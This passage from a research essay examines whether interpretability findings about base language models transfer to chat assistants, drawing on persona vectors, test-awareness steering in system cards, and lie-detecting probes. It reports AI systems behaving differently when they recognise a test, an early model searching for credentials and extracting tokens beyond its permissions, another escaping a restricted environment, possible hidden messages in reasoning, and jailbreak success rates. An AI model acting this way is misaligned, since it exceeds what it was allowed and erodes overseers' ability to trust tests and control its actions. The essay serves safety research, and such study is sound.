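3. The researchers keep pairs whose scores differ by at least 50 and take the difference between the two average activations, as in the search for a truth direction.

Marks and colleagues report that adding these vectors causes the corresponding behaviour, and that system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all strengthen or weaken them. Developers can therefore use persona vectors to detect a change in character after fine-tuning. One simple measure is

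shift = (mean of h after fine-tuning − mean of h before) · v / |v|

Here v is the persona vector and h is the residual stream at a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of a reply.

A developer could make a similar comparison before training. If the proposed training answers lie further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own answers to the same questions, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. The developer would still need to fine-tune some models to find out how reliable that prediction is.

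The "evil" vector breaks down into SAE features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to pretraining text on those subjects. This links the vector to pretraining, but it is weaker evidence than finding the vector in a base model, as the study of pretraining checkpoints mentioned earlier did. The use of prompts is another limitation, because a model told to flatter users may do so through a different mechanism from an assistant that agrees, without being told to, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Researchers could check whether the sycophancy vector separates this uninstructed agreement from honest corrections.

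### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also measured where the default Assistant sits among the characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, with 1,200 replies for each. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which these averages varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end, 3% of the range from the most extreme role.

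The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average across the other roles.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. For example, Qwen normally identified itself as a language model even when told to be an economist, but after steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Jailbreaks that assign the models a harmful character worked 65 to 89% of the time without steering, and less often when the models were steered towards the Assistant.

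The researchers tested whether the axis existed before post-training by running Gemma's base model on role-play replies that its chat version had written. The three main directions in the base model had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the chat model. The researchers also report similarities above 0.99 for individual roles, but these are less informative because average activations can share a large component whatever the role.

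They then added the chat models' axes to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had these base models complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in pretraining, and that post-training later connects it to being an AI.

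This is convincing evidence that base models have a similar direction, but both tests used something from the chat model. A researcher with only the base model might have found the direction from bards to consultants, but could not have known that the company would train an assistant at the consultants' end.

### When the assistant's character drifts

The researchers next tested whether the models stay near the Assistant end during a conversation. Three other AI models played the users, in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end when users asked for help with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one conversation, Llama failed to recognise that a distressed user was in an emergency and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

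The user's latest message affected the model's position on the axis more than its previous position did, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. A statistical model based only on that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the reply's position. Practical questions could also return the model to its normal range. After a jailbreak had made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, a series of requests for explanations had this effect, and Qwen then refused a question about fake passports roughly half the time.

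Distance from the Assistant is only a rough measure of danger. Its correlation with harmful replies on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful replies when playing the demon.

To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping:

h′ = h − u · min(h·u − τ, 0)

Here u is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If h's position is already above τ, nothing changes; otherwise the formula moves it up to τ. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to character-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. They also set τ from the chat models' activations, which a base-model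 study could not have supplied.

### A list of things to look for

Before fine-tuning, the toxic persona was one of 2.1 million features. A researcher could not have predicted from GPT-4o's base model that fine-tuning on bad car advice would activate it in the assistant. A base-model study can give developers a list of features to monitor, but they have to examine the chat model to find out which are active.

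Developers who have the training data may be able to do better. Wang and colleagues measured how adding the toxic persona feature changed the original chat model's loss on each dataset, and the change in loss distinguished incorrect from correct advice well. But they already knew from the misaligned models which feature to use. For a fair test, researchers would choose the features from the base model alone, predict which new datasets would cause misalignment, and only then fine-tune on them.

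Auditors also need a way to find the right feature when they don't know what behaviour to expect. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona came 58th and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A person can read 100 labels, but ordinary post-training could change many more features than narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually clear traces, as in the cake-baking example.

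Persona vectors require someone to name the trait first, so some dangerous traits may be missed. The 240 traits that Claude Sonnet 4 helped to compile include familiar human ones such as calm, petty and flippant. Marks and colleagues point out that an assistant may need traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off or the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. Harmful versions of such traits may be equally rare in pretraining text. For example, an assistant that followed any instruction from a copy of itself might not resemble a villain or activate the toxic persona feature.

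Researchers could train a model to have that trait and ask auditors to find it using only features learned from the base model. If the auditors succeeded because the trait activated a combination of familiar features, such as loyalty and obedience, there would be less reason to worry. If they failed while ordinary tests of behaviour revealed the trait, developers would know that low activity in persona features can't rule out this kind of problem.

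## Interpretability in the safety reports of released models

Outsiders can search for persona features only in models with open weights. Anthropic can search Claude before release, and since 2025 it has published some of the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These audits examine the assistant's own weights, as the circuit tracing in Haiku did. However, the models often recognise that they are being tested and may behave better because of it.

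### Changes inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot saved during post-training. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model, and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen on several sets of prompts. They didn't include the base model, so the comparison can't show changes that occurred before the early snapshot.

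One set of prompts, called honeypots, contained invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The feature that rose most on these prompts responds to fake or suspicious content. Here the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features weren't just responding to the model's own remarks that the scenario was a test. On a set of blackmail scenarios, the features that rose most were those for machine-generated text and for discussions of AI safety. Anthropic concludes that the model came to represent such scenarios more strongly as artificial.

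The researchers found the same trend in the model's outputs by exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4:

amplified logits = new + α · (new − old)

Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to 1 doubles that model's differences from Sonnet 4. The amplified model described honeypots as tests more often, and often did so earlier in its reply. It was also blunter with users who stated falsehoods, sometimes offering them a "reality check".

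Several features for factual explanation had become more active on prompts that test for sycophancy. Anthropic connects this to its behavioural tests, in which the model had become less sycophantic. But the feature with the second-largest increase on these prompts was for helpful, accommodating replies. If the model had become more sycophantic, that feature would have seemed to explain the change equally well. The features therefore add little to the behavioural evidence that sycophancy fell.

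Anthropic also says it found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception. Its evidence from the model's internals is that no features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed between the two snapshots, and it calls these experiments "far from airtight". The comparison would miss a deception feature that was equally active in both snapshots, as one inherited from pretraining might be.

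### Suppressing the signs of a test

To find out whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, such as one for fictional content. The other four were differences between the activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers steered the model against one direction at a time, at every token.

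| Test | How often the model called it a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering with ten random features produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the increase didn't come just from disturbing the model. Even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reasonably concludes that the results don't suggest the model is secretly misaligned.

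In longer simulated sessions, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model more willing to go along with harmful plans. In one session, it trained a system on user data that it acknowledged was off limits. In another, it managed a mine and treated the poisoning of nearby villages' water as an acceptable trade-off. Anthropic notes that the model mostly complied with bad instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

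These results matter because a model's good score may come mainly from the tests it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Its overall rate of misbehaviour in tests is

0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 5% = 1%

If nothing in ordinary use looks like a test, the misbehaviour rate there is 5%, five times the rate in testing. The honeypot results can't rule out a gap like this. Sonnet 4.5 labelled more than 80 of the 100 prompts as tests, leaving fewer than 20 that it did not. A model that misbehaved in 10% of unrecognised tests would have about a one-in-eight chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 of them.

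The researchers also checked how well the features predict behaviour without steering. They used the early snapshot because the final model gave too few replies that didn't mention a test. Among those replies, the activations of the four features that stood out in the earlier comparison predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Steering along these directions can affect behaviour, but the features seem to explain little of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

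### Does suppression reveal behaviour in ordinary use?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the experiment with a better control. The researchers compared directions for recognising a test with directions from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Only one direction had a substantial effect, the one from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing" with an AI having a conversation. Suppressing it made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts. Sycophancy stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

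This result may mean that the assistant would cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. But Anthropic suggests that the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. If so, suppressing the direction removes a safeguard that would also operate with real users. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by measuring how active the direction is during real misuse attempts in ordinary traffic. If it is about as active there as in tests, then tests without suppression are a better guide to the model's behaviour in use than tests with it.

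Steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested can also leave some of that awareness in place. In the blackmail scenarios, Opus 4.6 almost never misbehaved under steering, and it almost stopped mentioning tests. Anthropic then used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, to check whether Opus 4.6 still recognized the tests without saying so. Steering made this unstated recognition less common, but it still occurred fairly often. The low rate of blackmail is therefore weak evidence of what Opus 4.6 would do if it believed the scenario was real.

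The oracle's figures are also uncertain. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the model as aware of the test if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested it. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

of replies from a model that had recognised nothing. To interpret the rate, readers would need to know how often the same procedure flags ordinary conversations.

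In later models, what an assistant writes is a poor measure of whether it recognises a test. All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts in Anthropic's standard audit, but that suppressing its representations of evaluation increased deceptive behaviour more than it did in earlier models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

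Anthropic has sometimes withheld test results because it did not trust them to represent a model's behaviour in real situations. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation that it did not publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was in a test.

### Where the audits use a base model

Anthropic used the base version of Opus 4.6 to test whether the assistant hides information in its written reasoning, for example by using the choice between a numbered and a bulleted list to carry a message that a human reader would miss. It fine-tuned the base model on 11,000 solutions to mathematics problems, once with the reasoning written by a late checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and once with a paraphrase by another model. Paraphrasing should destroy most hidden messages, so if the messages helped with the answers,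 the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two fine-tuned models scored about the same on competition mathematics problems.

The base model served here as a fresh learner, so the argument holds even if its mechanisms differ from the assistant's. But the base model must be able to learn a hidden code from 11,000 examples. If learning the code required long reinforcement learning, neither version would have learned it, and both would have scored the same. The result also covers only mathematics, and an auditor would worry more about hidden reasoning during sabotage.

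Anthropic also traced a recurring error in Opus 4.6 to post-training, which had mistakenly rewarded the answer 48 on a problem whose correct answer was 24. The model kept working out 24 and then writing 48. An attribution graph linked the wrong answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. Researchers could not have found this association in a base model that had never received the faulty reward.

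Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, contains base-model evidence that is more directly relevant to safety. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless actions to complete a task. Some of these behaviours became more common during post-training, but many were already "present in the base pretrained model". This is a good reason to test base models for early signs of trouble, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism causes the behaviour before and after post-training. The researchers traced some of the behaviour to training data that had rewarded it, but had difficulty linking the changes to more general mechanisms inside the model.

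### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic also used features to search Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning records. The researchers listed worrying concepts such as deception and reward hacking, found a feature for each, and regularly checked samples of training sessions. They flagged a session if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged sessions, and people read the most concerning ones.

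In one such session, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched for the files that would determine its score. In another, a feature for guilt was active while the model, which had no tool for deleting files, emptied them instead. The workaround was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The features helped researchers find problems that they could then confirm by reading the session. A session in which none of the listed features was active could still contain a problem that the list didn't cover.

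Anthropic says that features active during reckless actions indicate some awareness that the action is unsafe or breaks a rule, and it makes a similar claim about the later Claude Mythos 5. These features might instead be responding to the text, since a session full of passwords and security commands describes something risky no matter who is acting. The researchers could test this by having the base model read the same sessions. If the features were equally active there, they would be weak evidence that the assistant recognised its own action as wrong.

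Steering experiments show that some internal states affect whether the model takes destructive actions. Steering toward positive emotions made these actions more likely, while steering toward negative emotions or careful, systematic thinking made them less likely. Features for breaking rules made an action more likely in some situations and prevented it in others, apparently by drawing attention to the violation. A developer could use these features to find sessions worth reading, but suppressing them might make the model more reckless.

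### When agents act on real systems

In one session with an early version of Mythos Preview, a user asked for a bug fix and a signed change to the code. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it, but the user insisted that it had signed changes before. It then searched the computer for access tokens and tried to extract them from another program's memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes other cases, including one in which an early version escaped a restricted environment and posted its method on public websites.

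Actions like these depend on conditions that neither base-model studies nor single-prompt circuit graphs cover. The task takes many steps, so an early failure can lead to a workaround much later. Tools give the model new text and ways to affect other systems. The environment may be badly set up, with a missing tool or an open connection to the internet. A circuit graph for a few dozen words explains one answer, whereas an agent's decision to look for passwords may depend on thousands of words of earlier commands, error messages and replies.

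Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it took a scenario for a test, but in the hacking incident described earlier, Mythos 5 went ahead after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. Suppressing that belief might have made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse and Mythos 5 behave better. Developers therefore can't use the size of the effect on honeypots to correct their estimates for agents, because they don't know whether to raise or lower them.

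### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can give a released Claude model the same kinds of prompts and count its answers. They can't check whether a feature's label is right, repeat the steering or choose different control directions. Anthropic publishes example texts for some features, so readers can judge whether a label fits those examples, but they can't see the texts that Anthropic left out.

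External tests can still help to interpret internal findings. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suggests that the model may already have had this ability near the start of post-training, and that it mainly became more inclined to use it.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that most of the AI models that judge Claude are themselves Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to some of the internal evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the oracle's descriptions of Opus 4.6, and a Claude model sorted the flagged sessions from Mythos Preview. A judge from another company would reduce this risk, though it might share some blind spots with Claude.

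Some conclusions also rest on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model has no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Relying on this comparison is reasonable if the judgement about Fable 5 was right, but any error in it would carry over to Opus 5.

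Some other companies publish less for readers to examine. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro, and complains that both companies mention tests without giving the results. OpenAI studied the toxic persona feature in deliberately corrupted copies of GPT-4o, not as part of an audit of a model before release.

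An outside institute could check some internal claims without receiving the weights. For example, it could send Anthropic an unlabeled mix of real and invented agent sessions and ask the company to sort them using only the model's activations. If Anthropic sorted them well, outsiders would have good evidence that the model's activations distinguish tests from real use. They would still need to test whether that difference changes what the assistant does.

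## What evidence would justify carrying a finding from base to assistant

Anthropic can examine Claude's weights before release, but many researchers can't study the model they're interested in and have to draw conclusions about it from another model. Biologists and economists have faced this problem for much longer, and philosophers of science have worked out when such inferences succeed.

### From rats to humans

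Aflatoxins are poisons produced by moulds on spoiled food. Toxicologists knew that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but had found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer than others, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Nobody could ethically run a trial on people, so researchers had to work out whether humans respond to aflatoxins more like rats or mice.

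In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel uses research on aflatoxins in rats to explain what he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good model for humans, researchers would seem to need to know already how aflatoxins act in humans, in which case they wouldn't need the rats.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare only the stages where the two species are likely to differ in ways that would change the outcome. Trott describes the comparison for aflatoxins in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Mice, rats and humans all begin to break the poison down in a similar way. Mice then detoxify the product very effectively, but rats and humans don't. In rats, the product binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which also appears in human cells in a dish. The researchers concluded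 that rats are the better model, without tracing the whole process in a living person.

They could skip some stages because of bottlenecks, as Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose the mechanism in rats is

C → A → B → E → Y

where C is exposure, Y is cancer, and all of C's influence on Y passes through E. If a change in C still changes E in human cells, then any differences at A and B were not enough to block the effect.

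According to Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, Steel's argument assumes that the mechanism in the animal has no parts with opposing effects. Given this assumption, the argument shows that the poison raises the risk of cancer in humans as long as the mechanism is intact in some of them, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or how many people it affects. Russo adds that the argument doesn't establish what the mechanism in humans is, since different mechanisms can produce the same result.

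### Does the method work for language models?

Steel's method requires researchers to know where differences are likely, and they have some idea of where base and chat models are likely to differ. Post-training changes representations of simple facts only a little. It has more effect on the links from those representations to the reply, the strength of some attention heads, and the processing at the chat template's markers. A researcher who wants to know whether an assistant will correct a false statement could therefore spend less time on how it represents the statement and more on what happens between that representation and the reply.

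Bottlenecks are harder to find. Everything in the prompt that affects the next token must pass through the residual stream at the last position after the final attention layer. But the vector there largely determines the answer, so comparing the two models at that point is little better than comparing their answers. Earlier in the network, information can get around a blocked component, as when backup heads in GPT-2 small took over from disabled name mover heads. In a long reply, information can also pass through the model's own earlier words, which become part of its input.

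The assumption about opposing parts is also doubtful. One class of heads in the GPT-2 small circuit makes the right answer less likely, and post-training could add a component that opposes an inherited one. If it did, researchers could confirm that the chat model retains every stage of the base model's mechanism and still be wrong about what the assistant does.

Finally, extrapolating from base to chat models differs from extrapolating from rats to humans in what researchers can do to the target. Researchers who have the chat model's weights can run the whole experiment on it, so the circle is no obstacle and the only question is how much work that takes. Without the weights, they can't compare even one internal stage. Steel's reply is most useful when a full study of the chat model is possible but would take a lot of work, while a few well-chosen comparisons would take little.

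### Transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, formalize the problem. They define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population in which researchers can only observe. They complain that researchers mostly list what could go wrong, which looks prudent, and seldom state the assumptions that would justify a transfer. Stating those assumptions invites criticism.

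*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with added markers for unobserved factors that could cause differences between two populations. Given such a diagram, a procedure decides whether the populations share enough to transfer a finding from one to the other.

In a simple case, the base model and the assistant differ only in the prompts they receive. Let e(z) be a component's effect on prompts of kind z in the base model, and D(z) the share of the assistant's use made up of such prompts. Then

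effect in the assistant = Σ e(z) · D(z)

For example, suppose a component changes 2% of answers when the user states no opinion and 40% when the user states one. If 5% of the researchers' test prompts contain an opinion, the component changes 3.9% of answers in the test. If 30% of real prompts contain one, it changes 13.4% of answers in deployment.

Khosrowi points out that this kind of reweighting is valid only if causes have equally strong effects in both populations and work through the same pathways. Post-training can change both the strength and the pathways. It seems to have roughly doubled the effect of Llama's opinion heads, and it gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a default of declining to answer that probably has no counterpart in its base model. A selection diagram for a base model and its chat version would therefore start with almost every component marked as potentially different, and researchers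 would need evidence to remove each marker.

### Eight tests

The first six tests below run roughly from weaker to stronger evidence that a mechanism has carried over. The last two address what the first six can miss.

| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| Known lineage of the weights | The chat model began as this base model, so the mechanism could have survived. |
| Same components located in both models | Something like the mechanism is still there. |
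| Same causal effect under matched prompts | The chat model still uses it. |
| Similar effect size | It matters about as much as before. |
| Persistence under the chat template and in realistic sessions | It still operates when people use the assistant. |
| Correct predictions of unseen behaviour | Researchers understand it well enough to forecast what the assistant will do. |
| Search for mechanisms that post-training added | Nothing the researchers could find overrides or bypasses it. |
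| Repetition after each model update | The results apply to the current version. |

A chat model inherits its base model's weights, so a component's position in the base model is a sensible place to start looking for it in the chat model. Position is a weaker guide when models are trained separately. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine training runs of each that started from different random weights. In nearly every run, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. A finding about a particular head is therefore weak evidence about the head in the same position in a separately trained model. Inheriting weights doesn't guarantee that a finding still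 holds, however, since LLaMA 1's refusal direction failed in Vicuna.

When researchers locate components in both models, they need to say in what respect the components match. Trott lists five: function, position, when they appear in training, connections to other components, and geometry. For a safety claim, function and connections matter most. For example, a head that still detects false statements in the assistant is of little use if the heads that acted on its output in the base model no longer do.

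Matched prompts should include text like the post-training data, or a test could miss what training changed. Du and colleagues tested this with 55 pairs of true and false statements extracted from the Tulu fine-tuning data. On these pairs, the maps of where Llama's base model and its fine-tuned version use facts had a correlation of 0.997, so the close match wasn't limited to statements outside the fine-tuning data.

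Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference in effect size they will accept. With a limit of 25%, for example, Llama's answer retrieval heads would pass easily and its opinion heads would fail. A failed match can still be informative if researchers know which effect is larger. Aflatoxin left more damaged DNA in human cells than in rats, which suggests that the effect in rats is a minimum for humans. Trott cautions that this compares human cells in a dish with living rats. Comparing a chat model in its template with a base model on plain text has the same weakness, because the conditions differ as well as the models.

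Adding the chat template doesn't by itself make a test realistic. In their study of sycophancy, Chen and colleagues ended their multiple-choice prompts with the start of the assistant's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token would be a letter. This made the effect easy to measure, but a real assistant could begin by disputing the user's opinion or asking a question. Researchers could repeat the test letting the model write the whole reply, then ask the same question late in a long session.

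Predictions are most convincing when researchers write them down before seeing the results and compare them with a simple alternative. If an assistant gives in to users on 20% of questions, someone who predicts it will never give in is right 80% of the time. A forecast based on the opinion heads would have to do better than that on new questions.

Researchers can search for mechanisms added in post-training by disabling the inherited one and examining what remains. For example, Llama's chat model still repeated the user's wrong answer on some questions after Chen and colleagues patched its strongest opinion heads. Weaker opinion heads could explain this, or post-training could have added another mechanism. Researchers could look for the cause by comparing the base and chat models' features on those questions.

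A finding needs to be retested because the developer's use of it can make it obsolete. Steel calls an intervention structure-altering if it changes the causal relationships it relied on. His example is an irrigation project that let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. The farmers then needed to harvest quickly, so landowners rented machines and labourers lost wages. Similarly, if a developer uses a lie-detecting probe to train an assistant not to lie, the assistant may learn to lie in ways the probe doesn't detect.

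### Which claims need which tests

A claim that the assistant has a capability needs the least evidence. If the assistant demonstrates the capability under a realistic prompt, researchers don't need a base-model study. Evidence about mechanisms helps when the assistant may have a capability but doesn't show it, for instance because it refuses. Good evidence would then be finding the same components in the assistant as in the base model and showing that they have the same causal effect. The size of the effect matters little, because the claim is only that the assistant has the capability.

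To support a claim that the assistant lacks a capability, researchers need to search for added mechanisms and repeat the tests after updates. The other tests don't apply because they trace a known mechanism from the base model to the assistant, and here the finding is that the base model has no such mechanism. The search has to cover tools as well as weights, and researchers should also fine-tune the model to see how easily it acquires the capability.

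A claim that the assistant usually does something, such as correcting false statements, is a claim about how often it does so. Showing that the assistant inherited a mechanism from the base model, or finding where that mechanism is in the network, therefore adds little. Researchers need to show that the mechanism causes the behavior, measure the size of the effect, check that it persists in realistic sessions, and use it to predict behavior successfully. They also need to look for mechanisms that the base model lacked, since one that opposes the inherited mechanism would change the rate. Finally, they need to count how often the behavior occurs in a representative sample of use.

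All eight tests are relevant to a claim that the assistant doesn't do something harmful, but they aren't enough without large behavioural tests. If a behaviour never occurs in n independent, representative tests, researchers can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 at that confidence, they would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. A base-model study could help by suggesting which situations to test more heavily.

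### A lie detector from a base model

Suppose researchers train a probe to detect lies from a base model's activations, and a developer wants to use it to monitor an assistant. The figures here are invented. The assistant deceives the user in 100 of 1,000,000 conversations. The probe detects 95% of lies and falsely flags 1% of honest text on the base model, but it detects 80% and falsely flags 3% on the assistant.

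| | If the probe works as well as in the base model | After the loss in transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Honest conversations flagged | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| All flags | 10,094 | 30,077 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 0.3% |

If p is the share of conversations that are deceptive, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the last row is

share right = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

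Lies are so rare that most flags are wrong even without any loss in transfer. If a person needs five minutes to check a flag, the loss raises the work from about 840 hours to about 2,500, and the reviewers find 15 fewer lies. A developer who looked only at the detection rate would see a modest fall from 95% to 80% and might miss the more serious change, the tripling of false alarms.

The probe could still be a useful first filter. Even after transfer, a flagged conversation is about 27 times as likely to be deceptive as one chosen at random, so a slower and more accurate check could examine the flags before a person does. The developer could also raise the threshold until only 1% of honest conversations trigger the probe, which requires ordinary conversations but no examples of lies. The higher threshold would make the probe miss more lies. For half the flags to be correct at a detection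 rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one honest conversation in 12,500.

Published results suggest that the invented figures are optimistic. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests linear probes on records of AI agents that use tools under pressure. On sessions by Gemini agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it had a 97.9% chance of ranking a random deceptive example above a random honest one. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the sessions with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold.

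The false-alarm rates are also for single turns, whereas the detection rates are for whole sessions. If an honest session has 20 turns and the errors are independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

of honest sessions. Among a million sessions with 100 deceptive ones, the monitor would find about 57 of these and flag some 332,000 honest ones. Real errors probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower that number, but a developer should measure false alarms over whole sessions before relying on such a monitor.

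*AgentDecept* replayed the Gemini sessions through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The result therefore shows that a model reading the record can often recognise falsification, but it does not establish what Gemini represented at the time.

With this design, a developer could keep the probe on the base model and have that model read the assistant's conversations, so the probe wouldn't have to be transferred. Amram's base models identified a secretly harmful assistant from its ordinary answers in much the same way. The method requires running a second model and would miss any lie that leaves no trace in the text. The developer would also still have to test it on the assistant's real lies, which may differ from those used to train the probe.

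If the developer does move the probe into the chat model, the loss may be much greater than in the invented example. Truth probes that did moderately well at detecting sycophantic lies in Llama's base models were little better than chance in the chat versions. A monitor only needs a direction along which the model's activations differ reliably when the assistant lies, even if that direction doesn't cause the lies. But if the direction does affect the reply, an update is less likely to break its connection to lying without anyone noticing.

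### Why not study the chat model directly?

Reiss (2017) objects to this whole way of reasoning in *Against External Validity*. He argues that an inquiry should begin with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would establish it. Researchers who begin with a model system do so because they can experiment on it, and he thinks they put certainty before relevance. The objection is stronger for language models than for medicine, because researchers who have the weights can experiment on the assistant as freely as on the base model. For example, a developer who wants to detect an assistant's lies with a probe should train the probe on that assistant.

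One reply is that studying the base model can save work, because full studies take a lot of it and many chat models share a base model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a full study takes 100 units of work, checking whether its findings transfer to a chat version takes 10, and a base model has ten chat versions. Studying each chat version separately takes 1,000 units. Studying the base model and checking all ten versions takes 200 if every check succeeds, but each failure adds 100 for a full study of that version. Starting from the base model takes less work only if at least three of the ten checks succeed.

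The saving also depends on the tool. Chen and colleagues moved sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes and found that, for small dictionaries, training the map between the two models can take more compute than it saves. They also moved linear probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 160 million, and these did about as well as probes trained on the larger model. That is encouraging evidence for reuse, but a linear probe takes so little compute to train that reusing one saves little. Most of the effort in building a lie detector goes into collecting realistic lies, which have to come from the assistant in any case.

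Lack of access to a chat model is a fairly weak reason to study its base model instead, because companies that withhold the chat model's weights usually withhold the base model's too. The reason is stronger when the chat model doesn't exist yet. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an effect that people have already observed, as with aflatoxins and liver cancer, from predicting the effect of something nobody has tried. For example, if a region has never had free bed nets against malaria, statistics from it can't show whether people will sleep under them or fish with them, though people there may be able to say which they would do. Likewise, a developer who has a base model but hasn't yet built the assistant has no assistant behaviour to measure.

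The developer could run a short trial of post-training, or check how well findings from earlier base models predicted the behaviour of the assistants made from them. Cancer researchers have a similar record for animal tests. Reiss quotes the International Agency for Research on Cancer's report that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals causes cancer in at least one animal species. To build such a record for language models, researchers would need to list confirmed cases of harmful behaviour in assistants and check how often the mechanism was already detectable in the base model.

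Reiss accepts that researchers can use model systems to learn what to look for. Mice and rats exposed to vinyl chloride developed angiosarcoma of the liver. When researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical, they could rule out most other explanations because the cancer is extremely rare. The agency may also call a substance probably carcinogenic to humans when the human evidence is inadequate, provided that the animal evidence is sufficient and there is strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in humans. By the same standard, a dangerous mechanism in a base model would justify a warning before anyone had seen the assistant misbehave, provided that there was strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in the chat model.
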